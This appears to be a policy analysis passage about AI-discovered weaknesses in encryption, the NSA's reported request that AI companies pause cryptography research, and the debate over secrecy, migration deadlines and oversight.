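The advisories left out which systems were weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how others responded. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main method on the web, were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that a common elliptic curve was "broken", though cryptographers may use that word even when an attack is too slow to be practical. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. *Cybersecurity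 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

Two sets of findings became confused. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards after assessing Anthropic's research. Soghoian points out that this reassurance appears to cover only the published papers and not the secret discoveries about older encryption. The Record reported that Britain's NCSC also said the published work was separate from the undisclosed discoveries. This clarification was useful because a company that believed the lattice papers had undermined the new standards might have put off adopting them.

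### Why hurry if the threat is not immediate

A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once somebody finds a way to break the encryption. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. Some secrets will be exposed if:

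*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must protect patients' records for ten years and needs five years to change its systems. The records are safe only if the old encryption survives for at least 15 more years, or 11 if the hospital can make the change in one year. Progress in AI may have shortened the time before the encryption is broken by an unknown amount, and the hospital can respond only by changing its systems faster. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to change their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

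The inequality leaves out the drawbacks of hurrying. Soghoian expects a rushed change to cost more than a planned one and to disable some important systems. A vague warning makes this worse, because an organisation that doesn't know which of its systems are weak has to treat all of them as urgent.

### The NSA's reported request

The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. Three days later, Reuters reported that Google had done the same, citing two unnamed people in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the two people said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had effectively stopped in November. Both said the NSA was also considering future rules that would require security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work,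 give the agency a "first look" at significant findings, and make companies limit what customers could do with commercial models.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that neither confirmed nor denied a pause. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping people develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

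They also defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Goldwasser had argued in Fortune the day before that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She favoured careful disclosure. Cryptographers have a particular reason to share this view, because they trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. If the most capable attackers stop trying, the absence of a successful attack is weaker evidence that the system is secure.

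The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Both the statement and the reports can be true, because a company can stop looking for weaknesses in encryption while continuing the rest of its research.

### Influence over a few companies

The NSA could have this effect because so few companies build frontier AI. An agency that wanted to pause research in an ordinary branch of mathematics would have to reach hundreds of universities, many of them abroad. The NSA had to persuade only three American companies, which already showed it their findings and which rely on the government for contracts, protection from foreign hackers and permission to export. They had also seen Anthropic lose its best products in a single day in June. Under those conditions, a company might well agree to a request without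 asking about its legal basis. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposed rules would be legally binding or who would enforce them.

Cryptography may not be the only subject of such requests. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, a practice he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He writes that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but he does not name them. If he is right, the agency does much more than inform ministers.

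VandeHei nevertheless calls the government's handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking", and there is a good case for that. By his account, no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test top models and deal with a sudden failure of encryption. Consulting the public first would tell attackers where to look. Officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work, and the pause limited how much there was to steal. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose business the pause affected, said the government was right to make these decisions because encryption was "a huge national security issue".

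Critics reply that a pause in America does not bind anyone else. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers spent those two months on the same problems, they would have made up about 60 of the 90 days. This is a rough estimate at best, because a lead in general-purpose models may not mean a lead in breaking codes. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found that large companies and independent experts also worried that controls would harm national security.

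Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to do the work. AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and one of Reuters' sources said some cryptographers might lose access to their own results once the government classified them.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but reads foreign ones, and a weakness that endangers the first task helps with the second. With a first look at every finding, the agency could use a weakness before anyone else could fix it. The government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, and Soghoian argues that this procedure favours secrecy. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the companies found, which only people with access to classified files can answer.

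The history of an earlier encryption standard gives some support to both sides. In the 1970s, IBM engineers working on what became the Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful method of attack and strengthened the design against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the method secret. Academics published it only around 1990, when the standard had been protected against it for more than a decade. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine that found a key in less than three days by trying possible keys. At the time, users could not tell that the agency's private influence had made the standard stronger in one way and weaker in another.

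A short delay with a fixed end is therefore easier to defend than a permanent power to stop research. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give the company about 90 days to issue an update before they publish. A similar deadline would force the NSA to justify any extension. It would also give banks and hospitals time to act, though changing encryption takes longer than installing an update. Congress could require the agency to report each request to the intelligence committees, so at least some elected politicians could object.

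The June order was hasty, but critics could challenge it because Anthropic announced it the same day. Liccardo's office questioned its legal basis within a week, and nearly 80 experts wrote to the officials responsible. If Reuters' sources are right, the pause at Anthropic began in October, and nobody outside could object until reporters found out about it.
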